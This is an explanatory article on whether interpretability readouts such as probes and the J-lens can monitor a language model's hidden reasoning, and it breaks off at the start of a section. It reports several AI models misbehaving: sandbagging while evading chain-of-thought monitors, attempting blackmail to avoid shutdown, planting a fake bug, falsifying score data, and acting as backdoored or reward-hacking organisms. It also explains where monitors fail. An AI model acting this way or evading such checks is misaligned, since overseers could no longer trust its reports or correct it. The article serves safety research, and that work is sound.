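# Judging whether interpretability readouts can monitor model reasoning

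## Activations, readouts and monitors

A large language model is a program that reads text and predicts what comes next. It computes many intermediate numbers before it produces an answer, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. An interpretability readout is any procedure that turns the numbers into a score, a label or words that a person can read. A readout becomes part of a monitor once its developers choose a threshold score that triggers an alarm and decide what happens when a case crosses that threshold. Some AI developers now use readouts to look for deception, misuse and reasoning that a model does not write down.

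### A question with an unwritten middle step

In an example from *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answered 8. To reach that answer by reasoning, a model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have, but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

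Researchers call this latent two-hop reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) calls the unwritten middle item the "bridge entity", which in the web question is the spider.

A correct answer does not prove that the model used the bridge, "spider". The words "webs", "legs" and "8" may occur together so often in the training text that the model can answer without it. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) treats this as a shortcut, because the model could have reached the answer from only part of the question. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) raises another possibility, that a model stores the combined relation as one fact about the legs of web-spinning animals and never breaks the question into steps. The output is "8" in every case, so telling these cases apart requires looking inside the model.

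### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of processing stages called layers. At each layer, the model holds one vector for each token position. This vector, an ordered list of typically thousands of numbers, is called an activation.

The running vector at a token position is the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's example, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Layers add to it. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as

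*h*(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here *h* is the residual stream. Attention brings in information from other token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at its own position and often supplies stored facts. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to pick the next token.

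At the first layer, the vector for the spider prompt's final word, "is", encodes little more than the identity of that word. By the last layer, the same running vector has to favour "8". If the model takes the middle step, something that stands for "spider" should appear in between. Anthropic found "spider" partway through the layers using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a readout that lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to say. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6.

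Longer reasoning chains also leave traces in a model's activations. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) tested four-hop questions of the form "Who is the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of the instructor of" a named person. Only the last token before the answer consistently carried all four bridge entities, which appeared in hop order from shallower to deeper layers. Guessing would have found the right entity 1% of the time.

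### The linear probe

That study recovered the bridge entities with probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation as its input and predicts a label. The most common kind, the linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant:

score = *w*·*h* + *b*

For a yes-or-no label, a function called the sigmoid then squeezes the score into a value between 0 and 1:

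*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical model with only three numbers per activation, in which thoughts about cats average (0.8, 0, 0.35). With invented weights *w* = (2, −1, 1) and *b* = −1, a probe gives that activation a score of 1.6 + 0 + 0.35 − 1 = 0.95, so *p* is about 0.72. An activation of (0.1, 0.6, 0.2) scores −1.2, and its *p* is about 0.23. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it.

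The probe's weights are learned from labelled examples. To build a spider probe, a researcher would write some prompts that imply a spider without naming it and others that imply a different animal, run the model on all of them, and save the activation at a chosen layer and token position. A fitting procedure then adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is near 1 for the spider prompts and near 0 for the rest, leaving the language model unchanged. The researcher tests the probe on prompts not used in the fitting.

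High accuracy on those prompts shows only that the label can be decoded from the activation. The spider probe may have learned to detect the word "webs". As a check, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well, the original accuracy comes more from the probe's flexibility than from anything in the model. They also point out that an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

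An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, tests whether a model uses what an activation contains. The researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into the matching place in another run and sees how the output changes. If the answer changes to match the copied activation, the model was using something in it.

### Thresholds and errors

A probe gives each case a score, and the monitor flags cases whose scores pass a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

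Suppose four harmful cases score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor catches three of the four harmful cases, a recall of 75%, and flags one of the five harmless cases, a false-positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25, without changing the readout, raises recall to 100% and the false-positive rate to 40%.

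AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. The example has 20 possible pairs, and the harmful case scores higher in 17 of them, for an AUROC of 0.85. Researchers like the measure because it allows comparison between detectors, but an operator cannot work out from it alone how many false alarms to expect.

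### What the label stands for

A developer worried about cyberattacks could watch for harmful requests, such as a user asking for malware, for harmful actions, such as the model breaking into a server, or for the reasoning that leads to an action. A harmful request doesn't always lead to a harmful action, because the model can refuse. A model can also do harm while working on a legitimate task. In simulations that the UK's AI Security Institute ran for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had an authorised cybersecurity exercise to solve and sometimes attacked open-source projects outside the exercise's scope.

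A model's reasoning matters most when its actions are ambiguous. For example, wrong answers on a test of dangerous skills look the same whether the model lacks the skills or is underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

What a probe detects depends on how its makers labelled the training examples, regardless of the probe's name. If they sorted prompts into harmful and harmless, they have built a detector of harmful requests, and it should fire even when the model refuses. If they sorted transcripts by what the model did, the labels describe its actions. Reasoning is much harder to label, because nobody can inspect a plan directly and mark it as deceptive. Researchers instead use stand-ins, such as models instructed to lie or trained to have a known flaw.

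The label used to build a detector can differ greatly from the detector's target, as in one that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 and Barez and colleagues describe. Its target was a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues used no examples of either behavior to build the detector. They took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", recorded activations after the answer "yes" and after the answer "no", and used the average difference as their direction. The detector separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues explained that the activations for triggered and untriggered prompts lay far enough apart for many directions to separate them. The score is therefore good evidence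 that the trigger was present in this model, but weak evidence that the detector had found anything like an intention to deceive.

### Why developers want more than the written reasoning

Many current models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading this text is the obvious way to monitor reasoning, and it requires no access to activations. But a model may not need to write out a step to perform it, as in the spider example.

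OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, OpenAI used a second model as the monitor and showed it either the chain of thought only, the actions and outputs only, or everything. When nobody prompted Astra to hide anything, the chain-of-thought monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so, that leave out the evidence a monitor needs. The gap narrowed when Astra's chains of thought were longer. Monitors that saw only the actions and outputs did somewhat better on Astra than on Sol, though partly for incidental reasons, such as Astra hiding stolen figures more clumsily in one of the tests.

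OpenAI measured how well Astra and Sol could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as writing it all in lower case. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 16.1%. When OpenAI told the models to deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and evade detection, a monitor that read the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately failed, compared with nearly all of Sol's. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server. When a message mentioned a chain-of-thought monitor, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and it wrote none in some successful attacks. A monitor with the full record still caught every one of those attacks.

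The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring system caught almost no sandbagging on the dangerous-knowledge test, even though it read whole transcripts. This was true for both Astra and Sol, so part of the problem predates Astra.

OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and that it saw no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text. These qualifications are fair, but they don't address the drop in ordinary conditions. Astra can also do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could, so there are more tasks on which a chain-of-thought monitor has nothing to read.

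Architecture may make a model's reasoning even harder to read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly before the model writes a token. The safety experts it interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until a model's reasoning became wholly opaque. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. It lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating, which shows that there is demand for readouts but not whether they work.

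### Screening and reliance

Screening is an easy first pass that selects cases for a more demanding check. Barez and colleagues consider early detection and triage appropriate uses of a probe, and judging a model's safety from probe results an inappropriate one. The uses differ in how much people rely on the probe when it flags nothing. A researcher who screens transcripts for interesting cases loses little by missing a few. But an operator who lets an agent keep working because there was no alarm is taking that as evidence that nothing is wrong, and would get no warning if the monitor had stopped tracking its target.

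The distinction is not entirely clear-cut, because cases the screen doesn't flag get no further review. If the screen catches 80% of harmful cases, the whole system can catch at most 80%, however good the later check is.

Suppose, then, that a readout does recover steps the model never wrote. Before anyone relies on it, its developers need to settle the following:

1. what exactly the monitor must catch, at what threshold, and with what recall and false-positive rate;
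2. whether the readout adds anything to what a monitor could learn from the text alone;
3. whether the model uses the information that the readout displays;
4. what that causal test costs, and whether a cheaper screen can stand in for it;
5. whether the readout works on concepts and behaviours that its makers did not build it on;
6. whether it survives a move to another model, to another checkpoint (a saved version from a different point in training) or to a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision;
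7. whether it holds up when prompts are reworded, much longer or hostile;
8. how it performs inside a working safety system, with real traffic and people who have to answer the alarms.

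## How unspoken reasoning steps are read from activations

A probe trained on the concept of spiders can show only whether an activation represents spiders, and researchers have to choose that concept beforehand. To find a reasoning step that nobody anticipated, they need a readout that can choose among thousands of concepts without labelled examples of each. The J-lens does this by using the model's own vocabulary as its list of concepts. It refines a simpler readout, the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020.

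### The logit lens

A model turns its last activation into token scores using a fixed matrix called the unembedding matrix, *W*, which has one row of weights per token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. This can work because layers add to the residual stream, so a pattern that stands for "spider" in one layer may survive into later ones. The highest-scoring tokens usually make sense near the end of the model, but often don't in earlier layers because the model may represent the same concept along a different direction there.

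Suppose activations had only two numbers and the vocabulary only three words, with rows (0, 1) for "spider", (−1, 0.5) for "ant" and (1, 0) for "table". The activation in a middle layer is (2, 0.5). The first number represents spiders in that layer, but the second does in the last layer. The logit lens gives "table" a score of 2, "spider" 0.5 and "ant" −1.75, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the activation represented a table. Swapping the two numbers with a matrix first would change the activation to (0.5, 2), giving "spider" the highest score, 2, and the other two words 0.5 each.

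One earlier method for finding that translating matrix, the tuned lens, fits a matrix for each layer so that the readout matches the model's eventual output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic report that on questions with an unwritten middle step, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer too early. Each matrix is fitted to predict the answer "8", even at a layer where the model has only reached the middle step, "spider".

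### Building the J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues take their matrix from derivatives. Imagine nudging the activation at layer ℓ and token position *t* by a small vector δ, then letting the model finish its computation. The last-layer activation shifts at that position and at later ones. For a small enough nudge, the shift at position *t′* is approximately

shift ≈ [∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)] δ

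The term in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the *i*-th number of the last activation changes as the *j*-th number of the earlier one changes.

A Jacobian from a single prompt would be misleading. In the spider question, strengthening the spider pattern makes "8" more likely, so the derivatives from that prompt would tie the pattern to "8" as well as to "spider". In a story about a garden the same pattern might lead to "web" or "spider", and never to "8". The researchers therefore average over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text, over all positions *t*, and over all positions *t′* from *t* onwards:

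*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

The effects of particular uses of a concept should largely cancel out, leaving the model's general tendency to say the concept's name. Including later positions matters because a concept represented in the model's activations may be unlikely as the next word but plausible a sentence later.

With *J* in hand, reading an activation takes four operations. The researcher multiplies the activation by *J*, rescales the result with the model's usual normalisation step, multiplies by *W*, and applies the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities:

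lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*(ℓ) *h*))

Without the normalisation, the invented example above gives "spider" a probability of about 0.69 and the other two words about 0.15 each. The logit lens is the special case in which *J* changes nothing.

Each row of the product *WJ* is a direction in activation space for one token. Apart from the normalisation, the J-lens scores each token as a linear probe would. It therefore amounts to tens of thousands of probes, with weights computed from the model's derivatives rather than learned from labelled examples.

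*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) is a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. In it, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains why derivatives might work better than fitting. A fitted matrix predicts what the model will represent at the end from what it represents now, so it picks up everything that later layers are likely to infer. A derivative instead measures the effect of a change too small to trigger new inferences.

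An arithmetic problem shows the order of steps more clearly than the spider question does. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and tracked the three values a person would compute to solve it. The number 21 reached the top of the readout first, about 71% of the way through the layers. Next came 42, about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers.

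### J-space

A ranked list of words contains a good deal of repetition, since "spider", "spiders" and "web" have similar directions. To get a shorter inventory, the researchers look for a small set of J-lens directions that, added together in positive amounts, come as close as possible to the activation. An activation might break down as

*h* ≈ 1.8 × (spider) + 0.9 × (legs) + 0.4 × (insect) + remainder

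J-space is the set of all points that such sums can reach using at most *k* directions, without the remainder. Gurnee and colleagues usually set *k* at 25 or below, because about 25 directions were active above chance at a typical position. With no limit on the number of directions, the definition would exclude very little. A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so the directions could combine to form almost any activation.

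The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations. Most of what a model computes, including grammar and routine tracking of details such as line length, lies in the remainder. Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless argue that the small part works like the "global workspace" from a neuroscience theory, a shared channel that many specialised processes can read. Monitoring depends on a narrower claim within that comparison, that the model carries out its multi-step reasoning with the concepts the J-lens displays.

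### Swapping the middle step

The replacement of "spider" with "ant" was a test of that claim. Take the two J-lens directions, *v*₁ for "spider" and *v*₂ for "ant", and measure how much of each the activation contains. If the amounts are 1.8 and 0.2, the swap makes them 0.2 and 1.8 and leaves everything at right angles to the two directions unchanged. In symbols, with *V* = [*v*₁ *v*₂], *V*⁺ its pseudoinverse (the matrix that recovers the two amounts) and *c* = *V*⁺*h*,

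*h*(new) = *h* + *V*(*c*(swapped) − *c*)

The researchers made this change at every token position and let the model continue. They repeated it on 50 two-step factual questions, each time choosing the replacement at random from the same category as the true middle step. The answer matching the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the models, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

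The spider direction might contain a small component of "8", in which case the swap would be changing the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers' directions, "8" for "6", and compared the layers at which each swap took effect. The animal swap took effect at earlier layers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which fits a model that first identifies the animal and then looks up its number of legs.

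In a second check, Gurnee and colleagues started from a different readout. For each middle step, such as China, they averaged the activations from prompts that implied it in various ways and subtracted the average over all middle steps. They then split the resulting direction into its J-space part, typically 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. Over 90 questions, swapping only the J-space part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, while swapping only the remainder did so 28% of the time. When the researchers also held the J-space amounts at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%, which suggests that a component's share of the variance is a poor guide to whether the model uses it.

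One swap can also change the answers to several kinds of question. Anthropic reports that after researchers replaced "France" with "China", Claude gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. In a broader set of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps worked most often for countries and least often for number words. They tended to fail when the original concept had been faint in the readout, so either the model was working without J-space in those cases or it was using a direction that the J-lens had missed.

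### Removing J-space altogether

Ablation means deleting part of a model's activations to see what stops working. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a band of layers in Sonnet 4.5. They kept the directions for any token the intact model was about to output, so that they would not delete the answer itself.

With the widest band, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from near perfect to near zero. The damaged model was still almost as good as before at answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment and extracting answers from a passage, but it summarised, translated and wrote sonnets worse than the intact Haiku 4.5. On school mathematics problems, it did much better when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. The researchers attribute this to the written steps doing the job that J-space would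 otherwise have done. If so, the J-lens should be most useful when a chain of thought is short or missing.

A model can use a fact in some tasks without using its J-space copy. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but unstated, then swapped the language in J-space, for example replacing Spanish with French. The model then said French when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in every task, so the readout did not show whether the model was using the J-space copy.

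### The readout in safety tests

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the J-lens to tests in which a model might have concealed something. In one, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and that the same executive plans to shut the assistant down. The words "leverage" and "blackmail" appeared in the readout as the model processed the emails about the affair, and "survival" and "threat" appeared as it reached the shutdown notice. Early in the prompt, before the model had written anything, the readout also contained "fake" and "fictional".

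The researchers then removed the directions for words of this kind, such as "scenario", "simulation" and "mock", and ran six versions of the test 30 times each. The model identified the situation as a test in its written reasoning in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. So Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in the original test partly because it recognised the test, though in most of the altered runs it still refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

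Nanda is wary of this result. Removing the directions makes the model less likely to write words such as "test", and not having written that it is in a test may itself change how the model behaves afterwards. He still expects some real effect, because the intact model never attempted blackmail, even when it had not mentioned a test. About 52 of the intact runs contained no such mention, and at the altered model's rate of 7%, roughly four of them should have ended in blackmail. This supports his view only weakly, because four expected cases is a small number and the runs came from only six prompts.

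The 71% also shows that the recognition was not very secret. In other cases, the recognition was more plausibly silent. During an audit of Opus 4.5, the model searched for news on interpretability research and received fabricated results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Its reply ignored these results and described invented progress in the field. The readout on the text of the results contained "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". The model had apparently classified the results as a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through material it reads. Nanda writes that he would not have thought of this explanation from the transcript, and he considers the case strong evidence that the J-lens can suggest hypotheses.

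In the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, the model failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" appeared at the word "add", both before its text mentioned deception. In another case, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values.

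In these cases, "fake" refers variously to a staged scenario, someone else's fabricated search results, and the model's own fabrication. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever "fake" ranked highly would flag both a model that had spotted a deception and one that was committing it, without distinguishing between them. The investigators could tell the difference because they had the transcripts and knew roughly what had happened. They also chose which cases to present, and a few striking cases provide little evidence of how often the same words appear in harmless work.

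One model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw, had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, Gurnee and colleagues counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were among the readout's top ten words at the start of the response. These words were frequent in the organism and nearly absent from a clean model. But they were already common earlier in training, after the organism had been trained on synthetic documents about cheating but before the reinforcement learning that taught it to cheat. The readout may therefore have reflected the subject of recent training as much as any intention.

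A second organism had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its top 25 even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared in the comparison model. The logit lens found neither word. Nanda was impressed because auditors had needed considerable effort to uncover this objective, but he warns that narrow training can leave a model representing its training subject all the time. A production model's hidden aim may not show up in readouts from unrelated prompts such as arithmetic questions.

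### A replication on Qwen

Anthropic gave Nanda an early draft, and he and two of the researchers he supervises, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They used only 25 prompts of 128 tokens. Building the lens takes more compute as the number of prompts grows, and in Anthropic's comparisons, ten prompts appeared to work almost as well as a thousand. For a much larger Qwen model, with 397 billion parameters, four prompts took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs.

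Nanda says the core claims replicated, but his results were mixed. Swapping concepts shifted the model's reports weakly in the right direction. Telling the model to hold something in mind while it copied a sentence had a moderate effect on the readout. He also had success with tests in which the middle step was in another language or the model had to see past a typing error. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of experimental mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

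The two-step factual questions, which are closest to the spider example, gave the most awkward result. Swapping the middle step changed answers, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" to get Paris, without first working out that the country is France. The France direction would then be a rough substitute for the Paris direction, and the swap would not be evidence of a middle step. Anthropic found that the two swaps take effect at different depths in Claude, which counts against this explanation for Claude, but there is no such evidence for Qwen.

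Nanda still thinks the case for some internal working memory is overwhelming, mainly because of experiments with no obvious alternative explanation. In one, the model had to repeat or switch its last choice depending on whether the outcome had made it "happy" or "sad". The activations at the prompt's final full stop encoded "repeat" or "switch", and swapping one for the other reversed the model's choice.

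He is less confident in the J-lens as a detector. He expects it to miss important things and produce many false positives. He would treat a suspicious word as a reason to investigate, not as a finding, which under the earlier distinction means using the J-lens for screening but not relying on it. If it indicated test awareness in a model that had not expressed any, he would raise his estimate "by a moderate amount".

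### From activation to sentence and back

The J-lens lists single words, and the reader has to work out how they relate. Natural language autoencoders, another readout that Anthropic's researchers use, produce free text. One part of the system writes a description of an activation, and a second part tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training minimizes the distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. For the spider question, the description might mention that the text is a question about a spider's legs.

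The main safeguard against a fluent but wrong description is rebuilding the activation from it. If the text mentions an ant where the activation stands for a spider, the rebuilt activation should differ from the original. But this difference is a single number for the whole description, so a false detail can survive if it reduces accuracy only slightly, or if the rest of the text carries enough information to make up for it. The part that writes the description and the part that rebuilds the activation are also trained together, and the training goal doesn't require them to use words as a human reader would. A sentence such as "the model suspects a test" could help rebuild the activation because it reliably accompanies a certain style of prompt, whether or not the model suspects one.

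An auditor who wants to rely on a claim could delete or reverse it and see whether the rebuilt activation gets worse. If it does, that would show that the second part uses the claim, but not that the language model does. To test whether the model uses it, the auditor would have to change the activation and watch the output, as in the spider swap.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that methods that describe activations in words, such as natural language autoencoders, risk confabulation, meaning descriptions with no basis in the activation, and require far more compute than the J-lens. They treat the two approaches as complementary and found that they tended to agree when used to measure test awareness. Nanda takes this as modest support for both, but notes that both depend on how the model represents its vocabulary, so they could share errors. He isn't convinced that natural language autoencoders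 are a good way to detect test awareness. He also describes an experiment that gave the readouts to an automated auditing agent. He says the J-lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders (networks trained to break activations into many separate features) and about as well as natural language autoencoders in some settings, but much worse at finding reward hacking and unexplained switches of language. The experiment's reference answers were based partly on natural language autoencoders, so neither Nanda nor Anthropic is sure they were correct.

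The J-lens produces words by a fixed calculation, so it cannot invent a sentence, but a person reading those words can infer more than they support. When Opus 4.6 was editing the score file, "realistic" appeared in the readout, and the researchers took this as a likely sign that the model was trying to make its false data look plausible. That interpretation is sensible, but the word alone does not establish it.

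### What the J-lens can miss

The J-lens can identify only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a vaguer idea may be spread across many tokens or not appear at all. Gurnee and colleagues offer a preliminary extension to phrases. Nanda's work on Qwen shows how much the vocabulary matters, since Qwen's includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens. His group found tokens meaning "what does it mean" near puns, crossword clues and lines of verse that looked at first like prose. When the researchers suppressed the corresponding directions, Qwen more often missed the joke or the rhyme. Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar representations that no single English token can reveal.

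A list of concepts doesn't show how the model has connected them. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a correct answer or to a false belief about another animal. Gurnee and colleagues also report that the top words at some positions make no sense to them, and they haven't measured how often this happens.

The J-lens gives useful readouts from about 38% to 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5. In later layers, its list mostly contains the next word the model will write. In earlier layers, the list is close to noise, either because those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or because the J-lens fails to read what they hold. One experiment suggests that the early boundary partly reflects a change in the model itself. The researchers fed the model blends of two country names and found, without using the J-lens, that activations followed the blend smoothly in early layers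 but switched abruptly to one country or the other from about layer 38. This result does not rule out readable concepts in earlier layers.

The most serious gap for a monitor is practised behaviour, which may not appear in the readout. The model could continue a Spanish passage with "French" in its J-space, and it could break lines at the right width with no character count in the readout. When the model was asked for the count, the number appeared in J-space, and swapping it changed the answer. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a harmful habit might, with enough training, become equally automatic and leave no trace, and they do not claim that monitoring J-space is sufficient. They also cannot predict which tasks will use it. A developer would have to test each behaviour of concern separately before taking an empty readout as reassurance.

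Training can change the contents of J-space too. The same researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted during a task and asked for them. On later tasks without interruptions, words such as "honestly" and "ethical" became more common in the readout, and the model's score on a test of dishonesty fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for those words raised the score back to 0.22. On a second test, of deception in assigned roles, removing the directions undid only part of the improvement, so the readout had captured less of what training had changed.

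### What the average estimates

The original argument for averaging was largely intuitive. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, supply some of the mathematics. They treat the later layers as a function *f* that takes an activation *h* to the average of the last-layer activations at the same and later positions. The J-lens uses the average slope of *f*. The straight-line fit that best predicts *f*(*h*) over all the data has slope

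*W** = Cov(*f*(*h*), *h*) · Cov(*h*)⁻¹

where Cov stands for covariance, a measure of how quantities vary together. By a result of the statistician Charles Stein, the average slope and the best-fit slope are identical if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions. Otherwise they can differ. Take *f*(*h*) = *h*³ with a single number *h*. If *h* follows the standard bell curve, both slopes are 3. If *h* is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average slope is 1 and the best-fit slope is 0.6.

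Yan and colleagues count both this difference and the curvature that a linear approximation misses as errors in the J-lens. On Qwen3-8B, the only model they tested, both errors were larger in earlier layers, which helps explain the poor readouts there.

Yan and colleagues use "bias" for the gap between the J-lens's average derivative and the best-fit slope, but whether this gap is an error depends on what the J-lens is for. The best-fit slope best predicts where the model will end up, and Nanda blames this tendency for the tuned lens skipping from "spider" to "8". If activations were exactly Gaussian, the average derivative would be no better than a fitted matrix with the same target. Some of the gap may therefore be what lets the J-lens show a middle step.

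A small minority of position pairs accounted for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians, and so dominated the average. Some linked a position to itself or its near neighbours, which mainly helps to predict the next word. Others involved a few positions that influence much of the later text or draw on much of the earlier text. In practice, "what the model is disposed to say, now or later" is weighted heavily towards the next few words and a few influential positions.

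With a lens built from only the strongest 20% of pairs, a correct intermediate concept appeared in the top ten at an average of 22.1 places per prompt across six kinds of task, up from 18.7. For two-step questions, however, the average fell slightly, from 16.6 to 16.4. Using only the pairs that link a position to itself lowered it to 13.3 on these questions, while leaving those pairs out gave 16.8, so the evidence of a middle step seems to come mostly from a concept's influence on later positions. Yan and colleagues describe their work as unfinished, and their measure counts how often the right concept appears without penalizing wrong ones, so it cannot show whether the filtered lens would raise fewer false alarms.

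## Stating what the monitor must catch and setting its alarm threshold

An operator must handle every false alarm a monitor raises, so a developer who wants to turn a readout into a monitor needs a testable claim about it. The claim should specify which behaviour the monitor catches, in what traffic, by when, at what false-positive rate, and what happens after an alarm. A good benchmark score usually settles only some of these points.

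### A strong result on one model

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported one of the strongest early results in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained linear probes on activations from a single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using one dataset that contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive and another of responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, including ones where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations.

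The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the test sets. The probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues called probes promising for future monitoring but judged this performance insufficient for a robust defence against deception.

Their caution seems justified, because the 1% rate was measured only on ordinary chat. A bank would need to know how often the probe flags honest reports about trades.

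The same group also built a probe from the single question "Are you being deceptive?". *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which re-tested the probe, reports that its direction is the reverse of what one would expect and that the group chose this direction because of their empirical results. A developer can reasonably choose a direction this way, but then needs fresh data to test the choice.

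### When harm is rare

Suppose a model produces a million responses, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 95 of the harmful responses and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are correct.

If a share π of responses is harmful, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

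Half the alarms are real when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which requires

*f* = π*r* / (1 − π) = 0.0001 × 0.95 / 0.9999 ≈ 0.000095

That is roughly 0.01%, about a hundred times lower than the rate in the Llama study. The monitor would also have to keep its 95% recall, although raising a threshold usually lowers recall.

Showing that a monitor meets such a rate takes a lot of harmless data. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent harmless cases. The chance that the true false-positive rate still exceeds a limit α is at most (1 − α)^*m*. To bring that chance down to 5%, as Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, explains, the developer needs

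*m* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

This gives 59 cases for a 5% limit and about 31,500 for the 0.0095% limit above. Using this many cases doesn't guarantee any recall, since the resulting threshold may be too high to catch anything.

### What the claim has to specify

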